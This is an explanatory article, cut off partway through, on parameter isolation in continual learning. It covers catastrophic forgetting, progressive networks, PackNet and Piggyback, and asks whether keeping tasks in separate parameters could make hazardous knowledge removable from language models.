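# Parameter isolation in continual learning and what it shows about making knowledge removable

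## What is parameter isolation, and why would it help to remove knowledge?

Parameter isolation is a family of methods for teaching one neural network several tasks in sequence. Each task gets its own set of the network's parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts), and training on later tasks may not change that set. Four methods from 2016 to 2018 founded the approach. Progressive networks add new layers for every task. PackNet and Piggyback fit many tasks into one network by marking out weights for each task. Hard attention to the task does the same with units, the nodes that the weights connect. All four were designed for continual learning, the field that tries to build networks that keep old skills while they learn new ones.

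The methods have since become interesting for a second reason, which is that they might make knowledge easier to remove. If a network stores each task in known parameters, deleting those parameters should remove the task. Developers of language models would like to do something similar with hazardous knowledge, such as the parts of virology that would help someone build a weapon. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained networks to keep chosen capabilities in chosen regions, which they could then switch off. Whether the older methods could also make knowledge removable depends on how they keep tasks apart, which in turn depends on the problem they were designed to solve.

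### Catastrophic forgetting

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network to classify images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. They made several tasks from it by scrambling the pixels, applying one fixed random shuffle to every image for task A and a different one for task B. The two tasks are equally hard, but each needs its own solution. The network trained on A and then on B, with no further access to A's images. Its error on B fell rapidly, but its error on A rose steeply from the moment of the switch and kept rising with more training.

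Training moves every weight in whichever direction lowers the error on the current examples. Once A's images are gone, that error no longer reflects any damage to A. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) by van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed otherwise. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than forgetting in people.

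The network forgets A even though it has room for both tasks. If the examples of A and B arrive mixed together, the same network learns both, so some setting of the weights works for both. Training on B alone adjusts the weights only to reduce error on B, so it won't necessarily find such a setting.

De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, measured forgetting on a harder benchmark, Tiny ImageNet, whose 200 image classes they split into ten tasks of twenty. A network simply trained on one task after another ended with an average accuracy of 21.30%, compared with 55.70% for training on everything at once and 5% for guessing. Its accuracy on each task had fallen by an average of 26.90 percentage points since it first learned that task.

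### Three families of remedy

Retraining on all the data whenever something new arrives would cure the problem, at a large cost in computing, and only if the old data still exist. De Lange and colleagues sort the cheaper remedies into three families: penalising changes to important weights, replaying old data, and isolating parameters. (Other surveys cut the field more finely; van de Ven and colleagues count six approaches.)

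Elastic weight consolidation, the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, is the standard example of a penalty. Write $a_i$ for the value that weight $i$ has at the end of task A, and $\theta_i$ for its current value. While the network learns task B, it minimises

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

where $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. The added term works like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value. The stiffness of the spring, $F_i$, comes from the Fisher information, which for each weight is the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood on A's data. In plainer terms, it estimates how sharply performance on A reacts when weight $i$ moves a little. The formula has a Bayesian reading too: what the network learned from A serves as the prior for B,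 and the springs approximate that prior by a bell curve centred on the old weights.

In the shuffled-digits experiment, the network kept much of A but could not learn B properly when every weight had an equally stiff spring. When the Fisher information set each spring's stiffness, the network learned B well and kept A.

Two further findings in the same paper are discouraging for removing knowledge. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that tasks A and B shared weights in the layers near the output, even when the shuffles were very different. They also took a network trained on the video game Breakout and added noise only in directions that the Fisher score rated as irrelevant to its play. This lowered the game score as much as noise that the method does allow for. Elastic weight consolidation therefore leaves the tasks mixed, and the Fisher score, which should show which weights matter to each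 task, underestimates the importance of some of them.

Replay methods mix stored examples of old tasks, or imitations from a generative model, into the new training data. This approximates interleaved training, which avoids forgetting. It often works very well, though it requires extra storage and computing, and keeping old examples can be a privacy problem. It also leaves all the tasks in one shared set of weights, without showing which weights hold which task.

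Parameter isolation is the only one of the three families that assigns specific parameters to each task. The idea is older than the methods that made it popular. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) cites a 2008 list by Richardson and Thomas of three ways to prevent interference. Two of them are forms of isolation: giving new knowledge new resources, and keeping representations from overlapping within a fixed system. De Lange and colleagues make the same distinction between networks that grow a new branch for each task and fixed-size networks that use masks to divide parameters among tasks.

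### How a network keeps tasks apart

The basic tool is freezing, which means holding a parameter's value fixed during later training. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, write the training step in a form that fits most methods of this family:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta) \odot (1 - A)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\nabla L$ is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and $A$ is a mask, which is a list with a one for every reserved parameter and a zero for every free one. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A reserved parameter therefore gets an update of exactly zero, whereas a spring-like penalty would still let it move.

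The mask in the formula controls which parameters training may *update*. A mask can also control which weights or units are *active* when the network computes an answer, by setting the rest to zero. A method may use either kind of mask or both, and a parameter can be frozen for a task and still be active in it.

A growing network can add parameters for each new task, but a network of fixed size has to free some of those it already has. One way is pruning. After training on a task, the least useful weights (usually the smallest ones) are set to zero, the others are briefly retrained to recover lost accuracy, and the zeroed weights are used for the next task. The network's free capacity shrinks with each task and eventually runs out. On Tiny ImageNet, De Lange and colleagues recorded no forgetting for either PackNet or hard attention to the task. Average accuracy was 49.13% for PackNet and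 43.57% for hard attention, against 42.43% for elastic weight consolidation. PackNet had the best accuracy in that comparison but was still some way below joint training, in part because each new task had only a fraction of the network to learn with.

Most continual learners also give each task its own output layer, or head. For example, one head might have two outputs for telling cats from dogs, and a later head might have two more for telling cows from horses. When the network is in use, each input therefore needs a task label, which identifies the task it belongs to. The label determines which head to use and, in an isolation method, which mask or branch.

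The label helps more than one might expect. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish task-incremental learning, where the network is given the label at the time of use, from class-incremental learning, where it is not. (In their third type, domain-incremental learning, the label is also missing, but every task has the same possible answers.) In the task-incremental case, the network is told that an animal comes from the cat-and-dog task and only has to choose between cat and dog. In the class-incremental case, it must choose among all four animals, so it also has to distinguish pairs, such as cats and cows, that it never saw together in training.

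They ran both versions on MNIST, with the ten digits split into five tasks of two. Elastic weight consolidation scored 99.06% with the task label and 20.64% without it, which is about what a network would get if it recognised only the last two digits it was trained on. Experience replay, which mixes in stored examples, scored 88.79% without the label. The methods with task-specific components could not be used in the class-incremental test because they need the label to select the component.

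When the task label is available, however, avoiding forgetting is almost trivial. One can split the parameter budget into a small separate network for each task, so learning a new task never overwrites an old one. On the digits, this scored 99.57%, ahead of most of the more elaborate methods. Zero forgetting is therefore less of an achievement than it sounds, and van de Ven and colleagues argue that a task-incremental method should have to beat separate networks by using what it learns on one task to improve performance on others.

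That help is called transfer. Forward transfer is the gain or loss on a new task that comes from having learned earlier ones, as when a pianist learns the violin faster than someone new to music. Backward transfer is the change in performance on earlier tasks caused by learning a later one, and catastrophic forgetting is its negative form. If everything an old task uses stays frozen, backward transfer is zero, so performance on that task can neither drop nor improve. Forward transfer is still possible if the new task can use what was learned on earlier ones, but separate networks rule it out.

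### What counts as removal

"Removed" is an ambiguous word for knowledge in a neural network, because a model can still contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its outputs. Three tests make the word more definite: the target knowledge must be gone, the rest of the model must still work, and the target knowledge must be hard to restore.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, make nearly the same demands of models whose weights anyone can download. Formally, damage to retained skills must stay below a small bound, and performance on the target must stay below a threshold under every way of asking and every attack within a given budget. They limit the budget because an attacker with enough computing power can always train a new model from scratch, so editing the weights can make recovery harder but not impossible. They tested methods that edit a finished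 model, using public models of up to 8 billion parameters and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and none of the methods met all the requirements.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) test how hard it is to restore removed knowledge. They build language models with small detachable modules, then score the model on general text, on the specialist fields it should keep and on the ones it should lose. Next, they fine-tune it on a small sample from each lost field (512 text sequences, about half a million tokens, in their experiments on dual-use subjects) and score it again. If the ability returns quickly, the method had only suppressed it. They point out that a much larger sample should produce partial recovery even in a model that was never trained on the field. Such a model is probably the fairest baseline for judging how hard recovery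 should be, since it has no hidden knowledge to recover.

Isolation looks like a way to pass all three tests. If everything the network learned from task A is stored in A's reserved parameters, setting them to zero destroys that knowledge, whereas a refusal would only hide it. The deletion does not change the parameters reserved for other tasks. An attacker who wants to recover A has no remnant to build on and must train more or less from the start.

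Some evidence suggests that this kind of separation helps in language models. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, steered its knowledge of biology into dedicated parameters and then set those parameters to zero. Fine-tuning needed 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the model back to the level of an ordinary one, compared with 13 million after RMU, a well-known method that edits a finished model. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 92 million, so by this measure deleting the parameters worked about as well as never teaching the subject.

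### Protecting a task and doing without it

The argument for isolation has a gap, and it lies in the claim about the other tasks. Suppose the network learns A with parameters $\theta_A$, freezes them, and then learns B with new parameters $\theta_B$. If B may use A's frozen features, the two computations are

$$f_A(x;\, \theta_A) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_B(x;\, \theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Training on B changes only $\theta_B$, which does not appear in $f_A$, so it does not affect A. Parameter isolation guarantees only this, and the guarantee is exact. If we then delete A by setting $\theta_A$ to zero, B has to run as $f_B(x;\, 0, \theta_B)$, which was never trained. B is a dependent task, meaning it may fail even though its own parameters are intact. Deleting B does not affect A.

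Parameter isolation was designed to protect old tasks from new training. Removal requires that the remaining tasks don't depend on the deleted one. Using a separate network for each task meets both conditions but rules out transfer between tasks. The original isolation methods were attractive largely because later tasks could reuse what was learned for earlier ones, but any such reuse could cause a later task to fail when the earlier one is deleted.

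Shilov and colleagues deal with this during training. Biology examples can update only the dedicated parameters, as in ordinary parameter isolation. On text they have confidently labelled as not biology, they also set those parameters to zero while the model computes its answer, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. The biology parameters may still depend on the general ones, but this does no harm when the biology parameters are removed. In a continual learner, the order in which tasks arrive determines which parameters depend on which, and later learning tends to depend on whatever was learned first.

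Deletion requests need not follow that order. Vahedifar and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot that learns from one surgeon after another and must, months later, erase a patient's influence. By then, several later tasks may have reused the parameters that the patient's data shaped. Adhikari and Kumaravelu (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, found that conventional unlearning methods harmed the retained tasks of continual learners, and that deleted tasks resurfaced without any attacker when the network learned new ones. The founding methods differ widely in how much they let one task use of another, and how far they avoid either problem depends on this.

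## How do progressive networks give each task its own column?

Progressive networks isolate tasks by adding a new neural network for each one. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) call each of these networks a column in *Progressive Neural Networks*. Lateral connections carry features from earlier columns into each new one, which allows transfer between tasks that completely separate networks would not.

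### Building the columns

The first column is an ordinary deep network. It starts with random weights, trains on task 1 until its performance levels off, and is then frozen. For task 2, the method adds a second column, also with random weights. Each layer of this column takes input from the layer below it and, through lateral connections, from the matching layer of the first column. Training on task 2 adjusts only the second column and its lateral connections, which are then frozen too. A third column takes input from both earlier ones, and so on.

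In symbols, layer $i$ of column $k$ computes

$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(W_{k,i}\, h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\, h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

Here $h_{k,i}$ is the list of activations, or unit outputs, in layer $i$ of column $k$. The matrix $W_{k,i}$ holds the column's own weights, and $U_{k,j,i}$ holds the lateral weights that bring in activations from layer $i-1$ of an earlier column $j$. The function $f$ replaces negative values with zero. Layer 0 is the input, such as a game screen.

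A new column starts from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from the old task's weights and adjusts them. If the old task is misleading, fine-tuning has to undo what those weights do. In a progressive network, training can shrink the lateral weights that don't help.

The equation also shows why adding new tasks cannot change the outputs for earlier ones. For the first column, the sum is empty, which leaves $h_{1,i} = f(W_{1,i}\, h_{1,i-1})$. In general, the output of column $k$ depends only on columns 1 to $k$. Their weights are all frozen once task $k$ has been learned, so the same input produces the same output however many tasks follow. The lateral connections must also run only from old columns to new ones. If column 1 received activations from column 2, its output would change even though its own weights stayed frozen.

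Later columns have no such protection when an earlier column is deleted. Column 3 uses features from columns 1 and 2, so its task depends on theirs, and deleting either column would remove inputs that column 3 was trained to use.

In practice, Rusu and colleagues replaced the plain lateral matrices with small networks called adapters. An adapter joins the activations of all earlier columns into one long list, $c$, and multiplies it by a learned number $\alpha$. This number starts small and corrects for differences in scale between the old features and the new ones. A matrix $V$ then compresses the list to the width of a single layer, and a nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns the result into the adapter's output, $z$, which enters the new column in place of the sum:

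$$z = \sigma(\alpha V c), \qquad h_{k,i} = \sigma(W_{k,i}\, h_{k,i-1} + U_{k,i}\, z)$$

The adapters make early training more stable and let the new column combine old features in more complex ways. They do not change the argument about forgetting, because they also run only from old columns to new ones.

### Did the old columns help with new tasks?

Because the design makes forgetting impossible, Rusu and colleagues mainly tested forward transfer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Each column output a policy, which gives a probability for every available action.

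"Progressive Neural Networks" reports experiments on three sets of tasks. The first was altered versions of the video game Pong, with flipped, shrunken, recoloured or noisy screens. The second was Atari games that have little in common. The earlier columns learned up to three of Pong, River Raid and Seaquest, and the last column then learned one of twelve other games. The third was a set of 3D mazes in which the player collects apples and strawberries and should avoid lemons and mushrooms.

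The comparison involved four baselines:

- a single column trained from scratch on the target task
- a column trained on an earlier task, with only its output layer fine-tuned on the target
- the same pretrained column, with all of its layers fine-tuned
- a two-column progressive network whose first column had random weights and was frozen without any training

The last of these has the same architecture as a real progressive network but no knowledge in its first column, so it shows how much of any gain comes from the bigger network.

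The transfer score is the area under the learning curve, divided by the area for training from scratch. The learning curve plots the average game score as training proceeds, so a method can get a higher transfer score by learning faster or by reaching a higher final game score. A transfer score of 100% means the earlier task made no difference. Each entry below gives the mean, then the median.

| Method | Pong variants | Atari | 3D mazes |
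|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Fine-tuning, output layer only | 35% / 7% | 41% / 21% | 88% / 85% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 181% / 160% | 133% / 110% | 235% / 112% |
| Random frozen first column | 134% / 131% | 96% / 95% | 185% / 108% |
| Progressive, two columns | 209% / 169% | 132% / 112% | 491% / 115% |
| Progressive, three columns | 222% / 183% | 140% / 111% | not tested |
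| Progressive, four columns | not tested | 141% / 116% | not tested |

On Atari, progressive networks transferred positively to eight of the twelve target games and negatively to two, while full fine-tuning transferred positively to five. The two methods were much closer on average than those counts suggest. Progressive networks with two columns matched full fine-tuning, and only those with more columns did slightly better. Those larger networks had already learned two or three games, while the fine-tuned network had learned one, so some of their small advantage may come from the extra experience.

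On the mazes, the mean is 491% but the median is 115%, so a few levels must account for most of the mean. Rusu and colleagues saw the largest benefits on the harder levels, where the baselines did poorly, and a ratio becomes very large when training from scratch yields almost no reward.

The random frozen column gives a clearer idea of what the old knowledge contributed. On Atari it scored 96%, slightly worse than training from scratch, so the extra capacity didn't help and the gain came from learned features. On the Pong variants it scored 134%, a gain of 34 percentage points, compared with 109 for a real two-column network. On the mazes it accounted for eight points of the fifteen-point rise in the median. Some of the apparent transfer on the Pong variants and the mazes is therefore probably an effect of network size.

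Small differences also call for caution because Rusu and colleagues ran each experiment 25 times with different random seeds and training settings, then averaged the best three runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, identical except for the random seed. Splitting them into two groups of five produced average learning curves that differed significantly, so selecting the top runs can mislead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) adds that taking a maximum over runs biases scores upwards. Rusu and colleagues selected runs the same way for every method, which should cancel some of the bias, but methods with more variable results still benefit more. The gap between 141% and 133% on Atari is too small to be strong evidence of a real difference.

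A follow-up study with a robot arm avoided part of this problem. In *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*, Rusu, Večerík and colleagues (2016) trained a column in simulation to reach for a target, then changed the colours or the camera angle. For each change they made 300 runs with different seeds and settings. Progressive networks scored higher than fine-tuning and were less sensitive to the settings. On the real arm, a progressive column reached 34 points, a good score for this task, after about four hours of training. Fine-tuning ended with a lower score, and a network trained from scratch never earned any reward.

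Other groups have found less transfer. In *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning*, Gaya, Doan and colleagues (2022) trained simulated walking robots on four or eight tasks in a row and averaged the results over ten seeds. Progressive networks scored 1.03, 0.98 and 0.98 on three types of robot, relative to a separate network for each task, so the lateral connections made no measurable difference.

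*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024) also used ten seeds, and measured forward transfer on a scale where 0 means no better than training from scratch and 1 is the maximum. Progressive networks scored 0.10 and fine-tuning 0.73 on different modes of the game Space Invaders, and 0.30 and 0.64 on modes of Freeway. Fine-tuning has an advantage when the tasks are this similar, because the old weights are already close to a solution, while a progressive network has to train a new column. On a sequence of robot-arm tasks that interfered with one another, progressive networks did better, scoring −0.04 against −0.21 for fine-tuning.

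Lateral connections can help, but they can also do harm. Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka (2026), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, tested a progressive network on twelve robot-arm tasks. It succeeded 77.4% of the time on average, compared with 90.3% for separate networks. It never succeeded at assembling parts or placing an object on a shelf, and these two tasks account for the whole gap. On the other ten, it did slightly better than the separate networks, at about 93% compared with 91%. Kushawaha and colleagues attribute such failures to lateral connections that are always active and bring in irrelevant features. They made the connections much smaller and added a learned gate to each one, a number between 0 and 1 that can reduce an old column's influence. Average success rose to 97.8%.

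### How far does a new column rely on the old ones?

Because old columns stay intact, one can measure where a new task gets its features. Rusu and colleagues did this with a version of the Fisher information, the quantity that elastic weight consolidation uses to judge which weights matter. They applied it to activations instead of weights:

$$F_{k,i,m} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \hat h_{k,i,m}}\right)^2\right]$$

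In this formula, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\hat h_{k,i,m}$ is the activation of feature $m$ in layer $i$ of column $k$, rescaled so that layers are comparable. The average runs over the situations and actions that occur while the network plays the new game. A large value means that a small change in the feature would change the policy a lot. Dividing by the total over all columns gives the average Fisher sensitivity:

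$$\text{AFS}_{k,i,m} = \frac{F_{k,i,m}}{\sum_{k'} F_{k',i,m}}$$

Adding this up over the features of a layer shows how much the policy relies on one column at that depth.

When a progressive network trained on Pong then learned a horizontally flipped version, it reused the early layers, which detect simple visual patterns, but relearned most of a later layer because the paddle and ball had moved. When the second task was Pong with a noisy screen, the network learned some new low-level vision as well. In the reverse order, with noisy Pong first, all of the vision transferred to the clean game. How much one task depends on another can therefore vary with which came first.

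Rusu and colleagues compared 72 three-column networks on Atari games. Transfer was best when the new column combined old visual features with some of its own, and worst when it relied entirely on the old ones. This is surprising, because heavy reuse should mean that the old features are valuable. The researchers suggest that the old features may lead training quickly to a mediocre solution from which it cannot improve, or may produce play that earns enough reward that the network never explores better strategies.

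In the experiments, as networks grew from two columns to four, the last column's features became less important to the policy, and fewer of them mattered at all. The networks also relied on a smaller proportion of the features in earlier columns.

A low Fisher score does not prove that a feature is unused. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found that noise in directions with a negligible Fisher score could still spoil a network's play. Rusu and colleagues checked their measure directly by adding noise to one layer of one column at a time and recording how much it took to halve the game score. The two methods agreed closely, but this check covered only two-column networks on Pong.

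More recent measurements show that a new column can rely heavily on earlier ones. Kushawaha and colleagues calculated how much of the signal in a new column came from each earlier column. In a column that learned to close a box with a real robot arm, 80% came from earlier columns and 20% from its own path. In the earlier robot-arm study, Rusu and colleagues gave a third column only the positions and speeds of the joints as direct input, so all of its visual information came through the two older columns. It learned to follow a moving target almost at once, whereas a second column trained directly on that task needed about four hours.

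### Why the network grows so quickly

The cost of all these connections rises steeply. Suppose that every column has $L$ layers of $n$ units. Its own weights number about $Ln^2$, and plain lateral connections from a single earlier column need about as many again. Column $k$ has $k-1$ predecessors, so it needs roughly $kLn^2$ weights in total. For $K$ tasks, this adds up to

$$Ln^2(1 + 2 + \dots + K) = Ln^2\,\frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

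The number of units grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of tasks. Ten tasks would need about 55 times as many weights as one column, whereas ten separate networks would need ten times as many.

Adapters do not remove this growth. Rusu and colleagues write that compression keeps each column's lateral parameters to about the size of the first column. But the matrix $V$ needs weights for every unit in every earlier column, so it gets wider with each task, and their appendix describes the growth as quadratic. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) measured this growth on handwritten character recognition, with 50 alphabets learned one at a time. The progressive network ended with 108 million parameters, while 50 separate networks needed 5.68 million in total. Its accuracy was 86.50%, slightly below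 the separate networks' 88.34%.

If later columns contribute little, they could be smaller from the start. This worked on the robot arm, where the column trained in simulation had 299,000 parameters and the one trained on the real arm had 37,000, including its lateral connections. *Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks* (Yoon, Yang and colleagues, 2017) made the size depend on the task. Its method first retrains the existing units relevant to a new task, then adds units only if the error remains too high. On three image datasets, it matched the performance of separate networks while using 12% to 60% of their capacity, and it outperformed a progressive network. But because it retrains old weights, it loses the exact guarantee against forgetting.

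Schwarz and colleagues stopped the growth by using only two columns. One learns the current task, and the other, called the knowledge base, then learns to imitate the first under a form of elastic weight consolidation. The method used 659,000 parameters for the 50 alphabets, but accuracy after one pass through them was 70.32%. It also stored what it learned from every task in the same weights.

The method of Malagón and colleagues keeps the old modules frozen and passes on only their proposed actions, not the activations of all their layers, so the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of tasks. These smaller connections save memory, but the tasks are still not independent because each module takes input from all earlier ones.

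*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) credits progressive networks with preventing forgetting by construction and lists two main limits: their quadratic growth and the need for a task label to choose the right column.

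## How do PackNet and Piggyback share one network's weights through masks?

A progressive network grows by a column with every task. PackNet and Piggyback instead fit all their tasks into one network of fixed size and give each task a mask over the network's weights. PackNet uses the masks to divide the weights among the tasks and trains each share on its own task. Piggyback keeps the weights of a pretrained network fixed and learns only which of them to switch off for each new task.

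### How PackNet makes room

Large neural networks tend to have more weights than they need, and researchers can often delete over half with little loss of accuracy. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) uses these spare weights to learn new tasks. Most of its experiments start with VGG-16, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They then train the network on three smaller datasets to distinguish 200 species of bird, 196 models of car and 102 kinds of flower.

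PackNet takes each task through the same cycle:

1. Train the network on the task, changing only the weights that no earlier task has reserved.
2. In every layer, rank the newly trained weights by absolute size and set the smallest 50% or 75% to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining new weights for a few passes through the data.
4. Freeze those weights for good. The zeroed ones are free for the next task.

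Pruning the smallest weights can remove important ones, because size is only a rough guide to importance, but retraining repairs most of the damage. The original network's top prediction was wrong for 28.42% of ImageNet test images. This error rose to 29.33% after Mallya and Lazebnik pruned half of the weights and retrained the rest, and to 30.87% when they pruned three quarters. Retraining takes about half as long as the initial training, so adding a task takes about one and a half times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

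Each task has its own output layer, but all tasks share the network's biases, the constants that units add to their inputs. PackNet freezes the biases after the first task, so a few of the parameters that every later task uses come from ImageNet training. Giving each task its own biases made no noticeable difference to the errors.

### The weight budget

VGG-16 has about 134 million weights below its output layer. If ImageNet keeps half of them, 67 million are free. The second task trains all 67 million, then prunes 75% of them, so it keeps 16.75 million and leaves 50.25 million. The third task keeps a quarter of what is left, and so on. In millions of weights:

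| Task | Free at the start | Kept | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 134 | 67 | 67 |
| Second task | 67 | 16.75 | 50.25 |
| Third task | 50.25 | 12.6 | 37.7 |
| Fourth task | 37.7 | 9.4 | 28.3 |

The $n$-th task after ImageNet keeps $67 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^{\,n-1}$ million weights. At these settings the free weights never quite run out, but each task keeps a quarter fewer than the one before, and the tenth added task would keep only about 1.3 million. A higher pruning rate leaves more weights for later tasks but fewer for the current one.

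### Why every task uses the weights of all earlier tasks

While the second task trains, ImageNet's frozen weights still contribute to every output, so training adjusts the new weights to work in combination with them. The third task then trains with the frozen weights of both earlier tasks active.

Mallya and Lazebnik illustrate this with a single 25-weight filter, a small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image to detect a pattern. PackNet keeps 10 of the weights for ImageNet. It then trains the other 15 on the second task and keeps 10 of those, which leaves 5 for the third. Each task runs on its own weights and those kept for earlier tasks, so ImageNet uses 10 weights, the second task 20 and the third all 25.

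In symbols, let $t_i$ be the number of the task that reserved weight $i$. The mask for task $K$ is

$$m_{K,i} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_i \le K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each mask contains all the earlier ones, so one number per weight, $t_i$, is enough to reconstruct every mask. Storing this number takes about $\log_2 N$ bits for $N$ tasks. For four tasks, that is two bits per weight, which adds about 34 MB to the 537 MB of VGG-16's weights. With its extra output layers, the four-task network took up 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks.

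Nesting also explains why PackNet never forgets earlier tasks. To classify an ImageNet photograph, PackNet switches off every weight assigned to later tasks, which leaves the network exactly as it was before training on those tasks.

Later tasks have less freedom in PackNet than in a progressive network, where training can shrink unhelpful lateral weights. PackNet can't shrink the frozen weights, which feed directly into the same filters that the new task uses. If birds, cars and flowers arrive in that order, the flower classifier runs on the bird and car weights whether or not they help, and the new weights can only compensate for them. Every task except the last therefore has later tasks that depend on its weights.

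### How much accuracy PackNet gave up

Mallya and Lazebnik added the three small tasks in all six orders and ran each order three times. They pruned the weights trained on ImageNet by 50% or 75%, and those trained on each later task by 75%. The table gives the average percentage error.

| Task | PackNet, ImageNet pruned by 50% | PackNet, ImageNet pruned by 75% | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
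| ImageNet | 29.33 | 30.87 | 28.42 |
| Birds | 25.72 | 24.95 | 22.57 |
| Cars | 18.08 | 15.75 | 13.97 |
| Flowers | 10.09 | 9.75 | 8.65 |

With the heavier pruning, the new tasks came within about one to two and a half percentage points of separate networks. ImageNet error rose by about two and a half points when the method pruned the ImageNet weights at the start, then stayed the same however many tasks followed. Learning without Forgetting, an older method that trains on a new task while trying to preserve the network's previous responses, had an ImageNet error of 39.23% after adding the same three tasks.

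VGG-16 is unusually large, with 140 million parameters, which might have made the problem easy. Mallya and Lazebnik therefore repeated the experiment at the 50% setting on two more compact networks, ResNet-50 (27 million parameters) and DenseNet-121 (8.6 million). On cars, the packed ResNet-50 had an error of 13.75%, compared with 12.99% for a separate network. For DenseNet-121, the errors were 15.55% and 13.15%. On flowers, the packed network did better than a separate one for both designs, probably because a whole network overfits to the dataset's only 2,040 training images.

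The order in which tasks were added mattered more. With ImageNet pruned by 50%, error on cars was 16.00% when cars were the first task added, 18.34% when they were second and 19.91% when they were third. Across the three datasets, error was about three percentage points higher on average when a task was added third instead of first. Mallya and Lazebnik attribute this to later tasks having fewer free weights, and recommend adding the hardest or least related task first.

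The number of weights a task keeps cannot be the whole explanation, though. When cars came first but Mallya and Lazebnik pruned 90% of the new weights instead of 75%, the task kept only about 6.7 million weights and had an error of 17.84%. When cars came second, the task kept about 12.6 million weights but had a slightly higher error. This may be because it had fewer weights to train before pruning, or because the frozen weights of an unrelated task interfered. The experiments don't separate these two causes.

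### What happened with whole filters

PackNet divides the weights within each filter among tasks, so the same filter gives a different output depending on which mask is active, and the network must run once for each task. Pruning whole filters would instead assign each filter, with all the weights that feed it, to a single task. If the connections from new filters into old ones were also kept at zero, old filters would receive no input from new ones, as in a progressive network, and one pass could serve every task.

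Mallya and Lazebnik tried this and found that it freed too little of the network. They could remove only 4,000 of VGG-16's 12,416 filters without substantially harming ImageNet accuracy. Of these, 3,730 were in the fully connected layers near the output, where each "filter" is a single unit. The other 270 were in the convolutional layers, which extract visual features from the image.

With cars as the one added task, filter pruning had an error of 34.78%, compared with 16.00% for pruning individual weights. Filter pruning also did worse on birds (35.73% against 24.23%) and flowers (13.31% against 8.79%). The paper's table comparing the two methods lists 13.97% for weight pruning on cars, but that is the error of a separate network. According to the caption, the column repeats the results for tasks added first, and for cars that result is 16.00%.

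Most of the gap on cars is probably due to where the free filters were. In another experiment, Mallya and Lazebnik pruned individual weights as usual but let the new task train only the freed weights in the fully connected layers and the output layer. Error on cars was then 34.61%, almost the same as with filter pruning. When the task could also train the freed weights in the convolutional layers, error fell to 15.75%. A method that separates whole filters might therefore do much better if it could free enough of them in the right layers, which ranking the filters of a finished ImageNet network by importance did not do.

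### How Piggyback learns a mask

PackNet's masks are a by-product of pruning. *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) instead trains only a mask and a new output layer for each new task, and leaves the pretrained network, or backbone, unchanged.

Training works by small adjustments, which are impossible for a mask entry that can only be 0 or 1. Piggyback therefore gives every weight $w_{ji}$ an adjustable score, $r_{ji}$, and compares the score with a threshold $\tau$ to get the mask:

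$$m_{ji} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_{ji} \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A layer with weights $W$ then turns its input $x$ into the output

$$y = (W \odot m)\,x$$

A weight with a mask value of 0 therefore drops out.

The threshold creates a difficulty for training. Nudging a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true gradient with respect to the score is zero almost everywhere. Piggyback gets round this by calculating the gradient for the mask entry as if it could vary smoothly:

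$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial m_{ji}} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_j}\, w_{ji}\, x_i$$

Here $E$ is the error on the new task. The method applies this gradient to the score $r_{ji}$ as though the threshold were not there. This estimate is noisy, but it moves the score in a useful direction.

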